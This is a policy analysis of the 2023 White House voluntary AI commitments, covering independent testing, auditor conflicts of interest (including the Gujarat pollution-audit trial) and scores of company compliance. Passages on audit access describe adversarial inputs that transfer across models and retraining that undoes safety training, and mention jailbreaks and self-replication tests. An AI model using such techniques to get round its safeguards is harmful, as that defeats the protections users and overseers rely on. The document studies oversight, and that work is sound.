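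Some who wanted binding rules also wanted independent audits. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" at a hearing on 25 July (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He proposed licences for high-risk development, with testing and auditing by "objective third parties" or, preferably, by a new government body. Morar and Trivedi asked for independent auditing, target dates and consequences for companies that fell short. David Lazer of Northeastern, who did not mention the voluntary commitments, wanted people outside the industry to be able to audit it.

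The table sorts 18 critics of the pledges by what they said about testing. It counts co-authors as one critic and leaves out news reports, people who mainly welcomed the pledges, and critics who did not discuss testing.

| Objection | Number | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted who would do the testing, or who would control it | 6 | Kahn, Slaughter and May, Nonnecke, Griffin, Ee and O'Brien, Lazovich |
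| Called for independent audits, without faulting the promised testers | 3 | Blumenthal, Lazer, Morar and Trivedi |
| Objected to voluntary or unenforceable rules, without discussing who would test | 9 | Steyer, Fitzgerald, Denton, Bender, Kak, Chandrasekar, Bart, Fayyad, Singh and colleagues |

All of the six critics in the top row except Lazovich also brought up the pledges' lack of legal force. The 18 people either chose to write or were asked for comment, so the numbers are a poor guide to wider opinion. Among them, a minority raised doubts about the testers' independence, and only Kahn asked outright who would judge it.

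### The case for the pledges

The White House agreed with its critics that promises were not enough. Bruce Reed argued that the pledges were a "bridge to regulation" because companies and officials could learn how to test models while they waited for a law. He told Diamond that the industry had made a mistake a decade earlier by warding off any oversight. Scharre called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The Center for AI Safety strongly supported the pledges in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and also hoped they would lead to binding regulation.

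The strength of this argument depends on whether the promises would hasten a law or delay one. On the day of the announcement, Axios warned that they could be used to justify going slowly on tougher legislation. Despite the criticism, Blumenthal cited them in support of legislation, telling the hearing that the companies' promises on testing and transparency showed such goals could be achieved without stifling innovation. Ee and O'Brien thought the pledges might become either a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

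Defenders also stressed that all seven companies had jointly accepted outside testing for the first time. Fist observed that the group included most of the companies able to build the most advanced models. In such a competitive business, a joint promise gave each company some assurance that its rivals would spend time on testing too.

Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection, told the Associated Press that the companies would not have come together under other circumstances. He called it "a pretty significant commitment" to let red-teamers try to break the models and then share the methods with other developers, according to Claims Journal. His description was generous, since the companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information.

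Nonnecke (2023) gave the fullest defence in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, published on 31 July, within days of the criticism in Tech Brew. Nonnecke argued that voluntary terms might be the strongest available in the United States, and that the promised testing and reports would generate documents the FTC could use as evidence. Nonnecke also argued that sharing information would help companies that faced the same risks but normally kept secrets from one another.

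Nonnecke argued that companies could challenge a mandatory rule in court. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a court had struck down a Maryland law that required online platforms to publish information about the political advertisements they carried, because the law compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. A law that forced AI companies to make data and models public might face the same objection and years of litigation, whereas a company would have little basis to sue over its own promise. But Maryland's law concerned political advertising, where American courts protect speech most strongly, and a rule that required safety tests on a product might fare better.

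Nonnecke also credited the companies with committing to tools that would give auditors and researchers access to data and models. The July text contains no such commitment, which would have been the best answer to the doubts about independence. In it, the companies offer outsiders rewards for finding and reporting flaws, and the only tools mentioned are for checking whether a company's system produced a particular picture or recording.

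The bridge argument and the legal argument explain why the White House accepted promises instead of a law, but not why the promises let each company choose and pay its own testers. Nonnecke applauded the pledges but acknowledged that the companies had "significant financial incentives" to produce evaluations and reports that showed their systems in a favourable light.

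## Research on testers chosen and paid by those they test

Nonnecke's remark about financial incentives was about the companies' own evaluations and reports. The same worry applies to an outside tester who hopes for more work from the company. It may not apply otherwise, because outside testers have no model to sell.

### How repeat business can bend a report

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer rehires a tester with probability 0.9 after each favourable report and 0.5 after each adverse one. A tester who always reports favourably can expect 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 more engagements, while one who always reports adversely can expect 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.

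A tester who gives only favourable reports can expect nine more engagements. One who delivers an adverse report and then goes back to favourable ones has a 0.5 chance of ten more (the next one and the nine expected after it), so the expected number falls to five. At $100,000 per engagement, even one adverse report costs the tester $400,000 in expected fees, although the contract pays the same whatever the tester finds.

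A tester who knows that unfavourable findings could put future work or access at risk may drop a doubtful finding or call a serious fault a minor one, even without being threatened or asked to lie. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should not depend on an audit's results, but they consider this insufficient because an auditor may still think that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Access matters to unpaid testers too, and Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing it.

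If someone other than the developer decides who gets the next engagement, the two probabilities can be equal, in which case the tester loses nothing by reporting a fault. The example also assumes that the developer prefers good news, but a company that wants to repair its product may not.

### The Gujarat trial

The best test of the mechanism comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

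The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

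Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants under a reformed system and left 240 to hire their own auditors as before. The reform had four parts:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
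2. **Pay.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings at the same spots, typically about ten days later.
4. **Incentive pay.** In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

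Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. This let them compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air), but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where a false figure would pass without looking suspiciously low.

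| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the reformed system still reported far more readings just under the particulate limit than the back-checkers did.

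About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Part of the average effect came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good evidence that those readings were genuine.

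### Which parts of the reform made the difference

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the trial did not measure the separate effects of random assignment, pooled pay and back-checking. *Outsider Oversight* cites the trial as evidence that auditors are more accurate when they are paid from a common pool rather than by the audited firm, but this attributes the result of all four parts of the package to one. Duflo and colleagues expected pooled pay alone to do little, because plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. They expected the same of back-checks alone, because a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor more work.

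Nine audit firms worked in both groups of the trial in the first year, and 15 did so in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed rules. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms, or by making firms richer, since a firm working in both groups would have had the extra money in both. Comparing each firm's readings with the back-checks gives weaker evidence, because the sample is much smaller. The effect is in the same direction but is not statistically significant.

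When the bonus began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. But auditors in the reformed group had reported higher pollution from the start, a year before the bonus began, so the bonus can't fully explain their higher reports.

For the 2023 pledges, the trial is good evidence that control over testers can corrupt their reports, but weaker evidence for any single remedy. A central fund to pay AI testers might achieve little if companies could still choose which testers it paid and nobody repeated the tests.

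### Evidence from other kinds of audit

Studies of other industries have mostly had similar findings, although they lack the trial's random assignment. *Outsider Oversight* collects several of them. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and they are less likely to return to an emissions station that has failed their car. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

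Credit ratings provide the closest match to the repeat-business example. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Rotating auditors between clients could weaken their ties to each client, but *Outsider Oversight* found mixed evidence for rotation, partly because an auditor who stays longer understands the client better. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that rotation in AI would require enough evaluators, and that each new evaluator would have to learn the developer's own systems.

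Audited parties commonly choose and pay their auditors. *Outsider Oversight* lists ten American systems of third-party audit, from organic food to nursing homes, and in six of them the audited party selects and pays the auditor. All six require an official body to accredit the auditor, a requirement the pledges did not include.

*Outsider Oversight* concludes that an outside audit may be no different in practice from a company auditing itself if the company also determines the scope and access, and little happens after the audit. HireVue, which sells AI hiring tools, commissioned an outside audit of its product, controlled the scope, and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the results.

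### What an honest tester can miss

A developer can also affect an honest tester's findings by limiting access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare black-box access with two deeper kinds. With white-box access, an auditor can examine the model's weights and internal calculations and retrain the model. With outside-the-box access, an auditor can examine the training data and read documents about how the company built and tested the model.

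White-box access helps auditors find faults because they can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail. The resulting attacks are often gibberish that a person would almost never think to type. Researchers have built such attacks using openly available models and found that they also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Retraining can reveal abilities that a model's safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. A black-box tester who sees only refusals would not learn what the model could do if someone stole and retrained it.

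They also give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. A black-box auditor can pose as many different conservative and liberal users and compare the answers. A white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two kinds of user. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander than any number of similar answers.

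Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide what to test, because an auditor who has read the company's own results can look for dangers that its staff neglected. But if the developer knows the auditor's questions in advance, it can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

Companies can object that deeper access could leak valuable and dangerous model weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work in secure rooms at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites, or run their tests remotely without being able to copy the model. They concede that building a remote system that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem.

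*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box testing, which shows how the actual system behaves, works on any model design, and carries less risk than deeper access. But the paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. A favourable black-box report may therefore accurately answer every question the tester asked and still miss a serious danger. For this reason, Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had.

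### How red-teaming exercises differ

Someone also has to choose the red team and set its instructions and deadline. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises, five by developers and one at DEF CON, along with 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, who should do it, or what the testers should report.

Some exercises had a specific aim, such as finding risks to national security, while others sought "harmful" behaviour in general. Two of the developers described six or seven months of red-teaming before release. Members of the public and paid online workers typically got 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept repeating whichever attack worked most easily, so dangers that were harder to expose could go untested. A company that hires a crowd for an afternoon will therefore get a different list of faults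 from one that hires specialists for half a year, even if everyone is honest.

Reporting also varied. Organisers published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, although one released a full set of 38,961 attacks. None published the complete cost. Companies often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the faults were gone.

All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. This is weaker evidence against the testing than it seems, because the DEF CON models were already public and a company that abandons a model has little reason to publish a report about it. Feffer and colleagues suspected that internal teams might never recommend blocking a release because of their conflicts of interest, while external teams might recommend it but lack the power to enforce it.

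*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024) found that in every case it examined, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But it argued that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that most of the effort still focused narrowly on technical weaknesses in models.

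### Attempts to measure the effect in AI

None of this shows how often a paid AI tester softens a report. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports that Bova and colleagues modelled markets for AI auditing and found declining incentives for vigilance, but this finding comes from a model rather than from data on actual testers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) still called for research on how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgements.

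*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measured the effect of letting developers choose which results to publish. It studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Users compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, so they have no reason to favour a company. But the site let a small group of companies, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred.

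In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then entered several versions in the real arena and found that a company could gain even when its versions were identical or nearly so. Every score depends partly on luck, and the best of ten probably depends on it a lot, so a company can bias the published result without influencing the testers.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. Part of that gap comes from the study's method, because the outside papers found by the search had to be peer-reviewed,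 while the developers' reports did not. The study left out dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons.

A fairer comparison needs a developer and an outsider to run the same test on the same model, which rarely happens. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a standard test, and 98.2% of them had results from only one party. For the 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported, developers supplied none of the basic details needed to repeat the tests, and outsiders supplied 16.6% of those details on average. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found any third-party evaluation in only eight of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights.

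These studies examine how much developers disclose, and they don't show that hired testers mislead anyone. Better records would help settle whether they do. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports state how the auditors were paid, what their contracts forbade, and whether they had an incentive to find faults. With enough such reports, researchers could at least compare testers who worked under different terms.

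### Pollution and dangerous abilities

The Gujarat researchers could catch a false report because pollution has an agreed measure. The limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and back-checkers used the same technology and procedures. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much an AI model would help someone build a weapon.

Simpler safety tests can also be hard to compare. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable scoring sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) re-ran cybersecurity tests on ten models with standardised settings. Where a test's instructions and published software were incomplete or disagreed, the researchers had to choose a setting, and they acknowledged that other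 choices might also be correct.

Much of the research also concerns the disputed kinds of failure that worried Friedler and colleagues. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness is open to dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with risks that almost everyone would recognise, such as leaking private information.

The Gujarat trial's figures can't be used to estimate how many AI safety reports are false. If a second team finds a danger that the first team missed, the first may have been lenient, less skilled or just unlucky. The lack of a standard measure in AI testing could also make favouritism easier. An auditor in Gujarat had to invent a number, while an AI tester can stop a day early, try weaker prompts or call a borderline answer harmless, and each decision may look reasonable.

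*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that testers register the harms they will look for, and their criteria, before anyone decides whether to deploy the model, which would make both harder to change quietly. But the paper says that better methods cannot remove the conflict of interest, and recommends independent evaluation to address it.

AI models are easier to back-check than factories in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first team tested, while a plant's emissions change from week to week. A second team could then repeat a sample of the tests on that copy, at least for questions with clear answers.

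Another difference is that the Gujarat regulator could punish polluters. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it ordered its most severe measures (closure warnings or disconnected utilities) in over 70% of cases. These penalties gave plants a reason to clean up once the audits became more truthful. Under the pledges, a company would have faced no such penalty if a truthful report had found its model dangerous.

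### Why developers might want bad news

AI developers often have something to gain from accurate testing, whereas polluting factories had little to gain from accurate audits. A model that leaks customers' data will lose business, and fixing it before release is cheaper than dealing with a leak afterwards. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on the company's experience of attacking more than 100 of its own products, and that much work suggests it wanted to find flaws.

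*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records the argument of some developers that they can evaluate their own models more successfully because they know how to prompt them for their best performance. An unskilled tester may prompt a model poorly and wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues partly agree, noting that the code and settings for retraining a model can take weeks or months to get right, and that outside auditors work faster if the developer shares them.

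This is a strong argument for having developers help with the tests, but not for letting them choose who judges the results. The commercial motive to fix faults is also strongest when the faults annoy customers, and weaker when they would harm other people or when fixing them would delay a launch.

A developer may also want a blunt report in private and a flattering one in public. As long as the findings stay private, it has good reason to keep hiring the toughest tester it can find. If it had to publish everything, it might prefer a gentler one, so a duty to publish could lead to worse testers unless someone else chose them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator, and that evaluators be allowed to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion,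 so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

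## What companies reported and how outsiders scored it

A year after the first seven companies signed the pledges, Melissa Heikkilä asked all seven what they had done about them and reported the results in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (MIT Technology Review, July 2024). Six replied and Inflection did not, according to Wang and colleagues, who reviewed the article in their own study. Heikkilä found that the companies had taken up red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but had made less progress on sharing information, letting outsiders report flaws and reporting to the public.

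The magazine graded commitment 1, on red-teaming, "Good". It gave weaker grades to the two commitments that involve a company giving up some control over its testing: commitment 4 (rewards for outsiders who find flaws) and commitment 6 (public reports).

The "Good" grade is also somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds. Heikkilä worked from short company replies and comments from outside researchers, so the grade mostly reflects the fact that six companies said they were red-teaming.

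### What the companies said, and what they left out

Transformer's coverage of the same anniversary was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies for the website AI Lab Watch, said most were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger listed in the July text. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not test specifically for self-replication but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a step toward it.

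Grant Fergusson of the privacy group EPIC said that even where a company claimed comprehensive red-teaming, "we don't actually know the results of their red teaming", or exactly what the company was testing for. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a test was thorough, whoever carried it out. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely and that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

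The companies gave another round of answers in November 2024. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that all the original signatories except Inflection had given details of their progress. Those companies all said they tested their latest systems internally and externally before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI said they also tested with government institutes in Britain and the United States. Inflection's chief executive, Sean White, sent a general statement that the company was continuing to work on "internal and external red-teaming", among other things.

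Miller noticed that the word "audit" was "conspicuously absent" from every company's update. The omission did not violate the pledges, but it limits what the updates can prove. Six companies reported red-teaming of their models, but none reported an outside assessment of the results.

Most of the big developers were publishing model cards or transparency reports, but these showed less of the companies' testing than Ben Buchanan of the White House suggested. At an event in Washington that September, he said the companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish such a report with each major new system, and that this report "shows the testing that they've done".

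Former employees gave a different account from the companies. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that AI companies were putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing and might miss dangerous abilities as a result. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a week. Both accounts concern internal tests, but outside testers are unlikely to get much more time if the launch date leaves employees only a week.

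### How Wang and colleagues scored the signatories

Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that each of the sixteen signatories had kept its promises, without asking the companies anything. They first split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the text. Commitment 1 became three indicators: internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, and coverage of all the risks that the text names. Scoring every company on every indicator produced 480 scores.

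They collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They counted only what a company had disclosed by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and analysis by outsiders. A company's score therefore couldn't fall because of a newspaper report about a rushed test, or rise because of a test that only the tester had written about.

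A score of zero could mean either that Wang and colleagues had found no evidence or that they had found some and judged it insufficient. They acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing any proof.

Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the outside scorers used the company's flagship, which was sometimes an awkward choice. For Google, they used Gemini 1.0, which had come out a year before the cut-off. For Microsoft, they used its own Phi-4, although Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models.

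Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people choosing between yes and no will often agree by luck. If both had handed out points at random, at the study's final average rate of 53.3%, they would have agreed about half the time (0.533² + 0.467² ≈ 0.502). Cohen's kappa, a common measure that removes agreement by luck, would then be roughly

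(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51,

where 0 is no better than luck and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually call a value of that size moderate. The whole team discussed the other 117 scores until it agreed on them. Wang and colleagues blame many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the pledges, which seems fair, but it also means that a different team could have reached different scores from the same documents.

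The average overall score differs slightly between published versions of the study by Wang and colleagues. It is 52% in one abstract and 54% in the abstract of the abridged conference paper. The latest full text, revised in September 2025, has 53% in the abstract and 53.3% in the body. The scores that follow come from that full text. It still contains some slips (Palantir's overall score is 36.7% in one place and 47% in another), but the red-teaming scores are the same in its summary tables and its company-by-company appendix.

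### The red-teaming scores, company by company

The table gives the three red-teaming indicators and the reason for each decision on external red-teaming. "DEF CON" refers to the public red-teaming event of August 2023, which Wang and colleagues call the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

| Company | Internal | External | All named risks | Reason for the external score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | No | No | No | Outside security researchers and a bug bounty, but no organised red-teaming |
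| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No relevant evidence found |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outside biosecurity experts; DEF CON |
| Apple | No | No | No | Some outside participants, but no detailed programme |
| Cohere | No | Yes | No | DEF CON only |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | A small set of outside groups; DEF CON |
| IBM | No | No | No | An outside firm took part, but IBM did not explain how |
| Inflection | No | No | No | Said it commissioned outside experts, without details |
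| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Outside experts; DEF CON |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Unclear whether outsiders had tested its models |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | DEF CON only |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own network of outside experts |
| Palantir | No | No | No | No relevant evidence found |
| Salesforce | No | No | No | Two outside exercises, with too few details to judge |
| Scale AI | No | Yes | No | DEF CON only |
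| Stability AI | No | Yes | No | DEF CON only |
| **Total** | **7** | **8** | **2** | |

The companies earned 17 of the 48 available points, or 35%. Six of the sixteen earned none at all.

Six of the original seven companies told Miller that they ran external tests before release, and Inflection mentioned external red-teaming in its statement. Wang and colleagues found adequate public evidence for four of the seven (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection may well have used outside testers, but the public had only the companies' own statements to rely on.

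Amazon scored zero for external red-teaming. That looks harsh because its technical report does mention some, but a passing mention would probably not have met the standard.

### Four points from one event

Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their external red-teaming points solely by taking part in the DEF CON event. All four signed the pledges in September 2023, a month after the event. Without the event, no company that signed in September would have earned a point for external red-teaming, and the number of companies with one would fall from eight to four.

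It is hard to see how the August 2023 event in Las Vegas could fulfil a promise to red-team each major new model. It took place before the four companies made that promise, and three of them (Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI) were scored on flagship models released in 2024, which participants could not have tested at the event.

Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, and scored zero. It had not explained which risks the internal exercises covered or how it had organised the external ones. The scoring rule is defensible, because the number of exercises is weak evidence of their quality. But it meant that one company could earn the point through a single public event while another missed it after two external exercises on its own systems.

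The DEF CON points rest on testers the companies had not chosen. The other four cases had better evidence of serious outside testing, but the companies seem to have arranged that testing themselves. OpenAI's evidence, for example, was a network of experts it had set up.

### Coverage of the named risks

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for covering every risk the pledges name. Several others came close. Amazon and Meta lacked evidence of testing for self-replication and the effects of tool use, Google lacked evidence on tool use, and Microsoft's testing framework left out self-replication. Nvidia's account did not sufficiently cover weapons or cyberattacks.

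This matches what Stein-Perlman had told Transformer about Microsoft and Meta months earlier. The agreement makes the gap more believable, especially since Meta had admitted part of it.

The evidence for Anthropic's point is slightly weaker than for OpenAI's. For OpenAI, the appendix cites a system card that covers all the risks through external red-teaming. For Anthropic, it cites red-teaming on national security, weapons of mass destruction and "trust and safety", a broad label for everyday harms to users. A separate entry credits Anthropic with publishing tests of autonomous replication. Neither Anthropic entry mentions tool use, which Google lost its point for omitting.

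The coverage indicator does not depend on who tested for each risk, so a company could earn it by using only its own employees, or by giving outsiders the easy subjects and keeping the sensitive ones in-house.

### What the external red-teaming point did not measure

The appendix's test for external red-teaming required a company to distinguish between its internal and external efforts and to describe the outside team's role and activities. The external part had to be a structured, organised exercise devoted to external red-teaming, and a bug bounty did not count.

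The test does not cover who chose the outsiders, who paid them, how much access they had, or whether they could publish. It repeats the phrase "independent domain experts" from the pledges but does not define it or check that the experts were independent. Larkfield, the imaginary company that paid three consultants and required them to stay silent, would earn the point by adding a decent paragraph on what the consultants did.

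OpenAI's and Anthropic's perfect scores for red-teaming are evidence of broad, documented testing, but not evidence for or against its independence. The same is true of the zeros. IBM's outside firm might have had complete freedom even though IBM scored zero.

The study set out to measure whether companies had kept their promises. The pledges didn't say who would choose or pay the testers, so the study could not fairly deduct points on either count. As a result, nobody can use the scores to answer critics who doubted the testers' independence.

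The overall scores are even less suited to the purpose. Only three of the 30 indicators concern red-teaming. Another four concern watermarks and similar marks on audio and pictures, and companies whose models produce neither received those points by default. IBM scored 53.3% overall, exactly the average, with no points for red-teaming.

### Whether the public learned what testers found

Wang and colleagues scored the promise in commitment 6 to publish the results of adversarial testing as a separate indicator. Five of the sixteen companies received credit for it: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

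Google described three kinds of external testing in its Gemini report but gave no results. Like Amazon, Meta and Apple described only their methods. These omissions are harder to excuse than the gaps in red-teaming because commitment 6 is a promise to publish, and its exception for dangerous details doesn't cover withholding everything testers found.

Five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also earned the point for publishing safety evaluations of severe risks, such as weapons or child safety. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are in both groups.

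Buchanan was right that companies were publishing reports, and all sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. But he said the reports showed the testing, and Wang and colleagues could not find the results of adversarial tests for eleven of the sixteen signatories. The original seven did slightly better, with results found for three of them.

Buchanan was probably thinking of the largest developers. He also mentioned tests of performance and of made-up answers, which the reports often included. On red-teaming, the evidence supports Fergusson's complaint more than Buchanan's praise.

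Taken together, the indicators show that outside findings rarely reached the public. Eight companies scored a point for external red-teaming, and three of those (Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI) also scored one for publishing results. Nvidia's outside testing was the DEF CON event, so the results in its technical report came from other work. Anthropic's entry mentions results from red-teaming on its usage policies but doesn't specify who did it. Only OpenAI's entry says the published results came from external red-teaming.

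IBM earned a point for publishing red-teaming results but none for red-teaming itself, because the two indicators required different details. Microsoft also published results without making clear whether any outsider had contributed to them.

Wang and colleagues gave only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, a point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Meta had argued that its public releases counted as information sharing, but the researchers required information that wasn't already public. Every signatory had joined the institute's consortium, but the researchers did not count membership as sharing because they found no evidence that companies passed on private information there.

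### Bounties for uninvited testers

Wang and colleagues gave companies an average score of 34% on commitment 4, which covers bounties. That was one of the lowest averages among the eight commitments, and half the companies scored zero.

The average score of 34% for Commitment 4 is too low. Companies could meet the commitment by either starting a new bounty programme or extending an existing one, but Wang and colleagues scored these as separate indicators, so a company that did only one got half marks. Inflection started a new programme but lost a point because it had no existing one to extend. If either one counts in full, eight of the sixteen companies complied, and the average should be 50%.

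The eight were all seven July signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and Adobe, one of eight companies that signed in September. Apple had no qualifying bounty, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A bounty can still exclude the faults that matter most. Transformer reported in 2024 that the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and cases where a model helps with misuse. Stein-Perlman thought the pledge was so vague that such programmes arguably complied. Inflection's bounty and one of Anthropic's were by invitation only, so the companies chose the testers.

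The sources conflict on whether OpenAI's bounty covered problems with its models. Transformer reported that it excluded them, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for including them, citing a 2023 document that predates Transformer's report. Unless OpenAI changed the rules in between, one of the two sources is wrong, and OpenAI's full marks for commitment 4 are less certain than they appear.

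### Later safety indexes

Nobody has repeated the scoring study for 2025 or 2026. The nearest substitute is a regular index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Its reviewers grade companies on their general safety practices, not on whether they kept the 2023 pledges.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, covered seven companies. Only three reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities, and one reviewer criticised how little companies were investing in third-party evaluations. In the institute's press release, Hardin (2025) was more positive about OpenAI and Anthropic, crediting them with progress on external assessment of their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how a company will handle severe risks.

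The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared a year later, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, one of which is risk assessment. Three of the six indicators in that area concern outsiders:

- whether third-party experts check the quality and accuracy of the developer's own safety evaluations;
- whether independent, unaffiliated experts get meaningful access to a model before its release;
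- whether the developer rewards people who find safety problems in its models.

The first of these comes close to an audit, which Miller found missing in 2024. The second covers affiliation, access and timing, none of which Wang and colleagues tested for.

| Company | Risk assessment grade | Signed the 2023 pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | Yes (as Google) |
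| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
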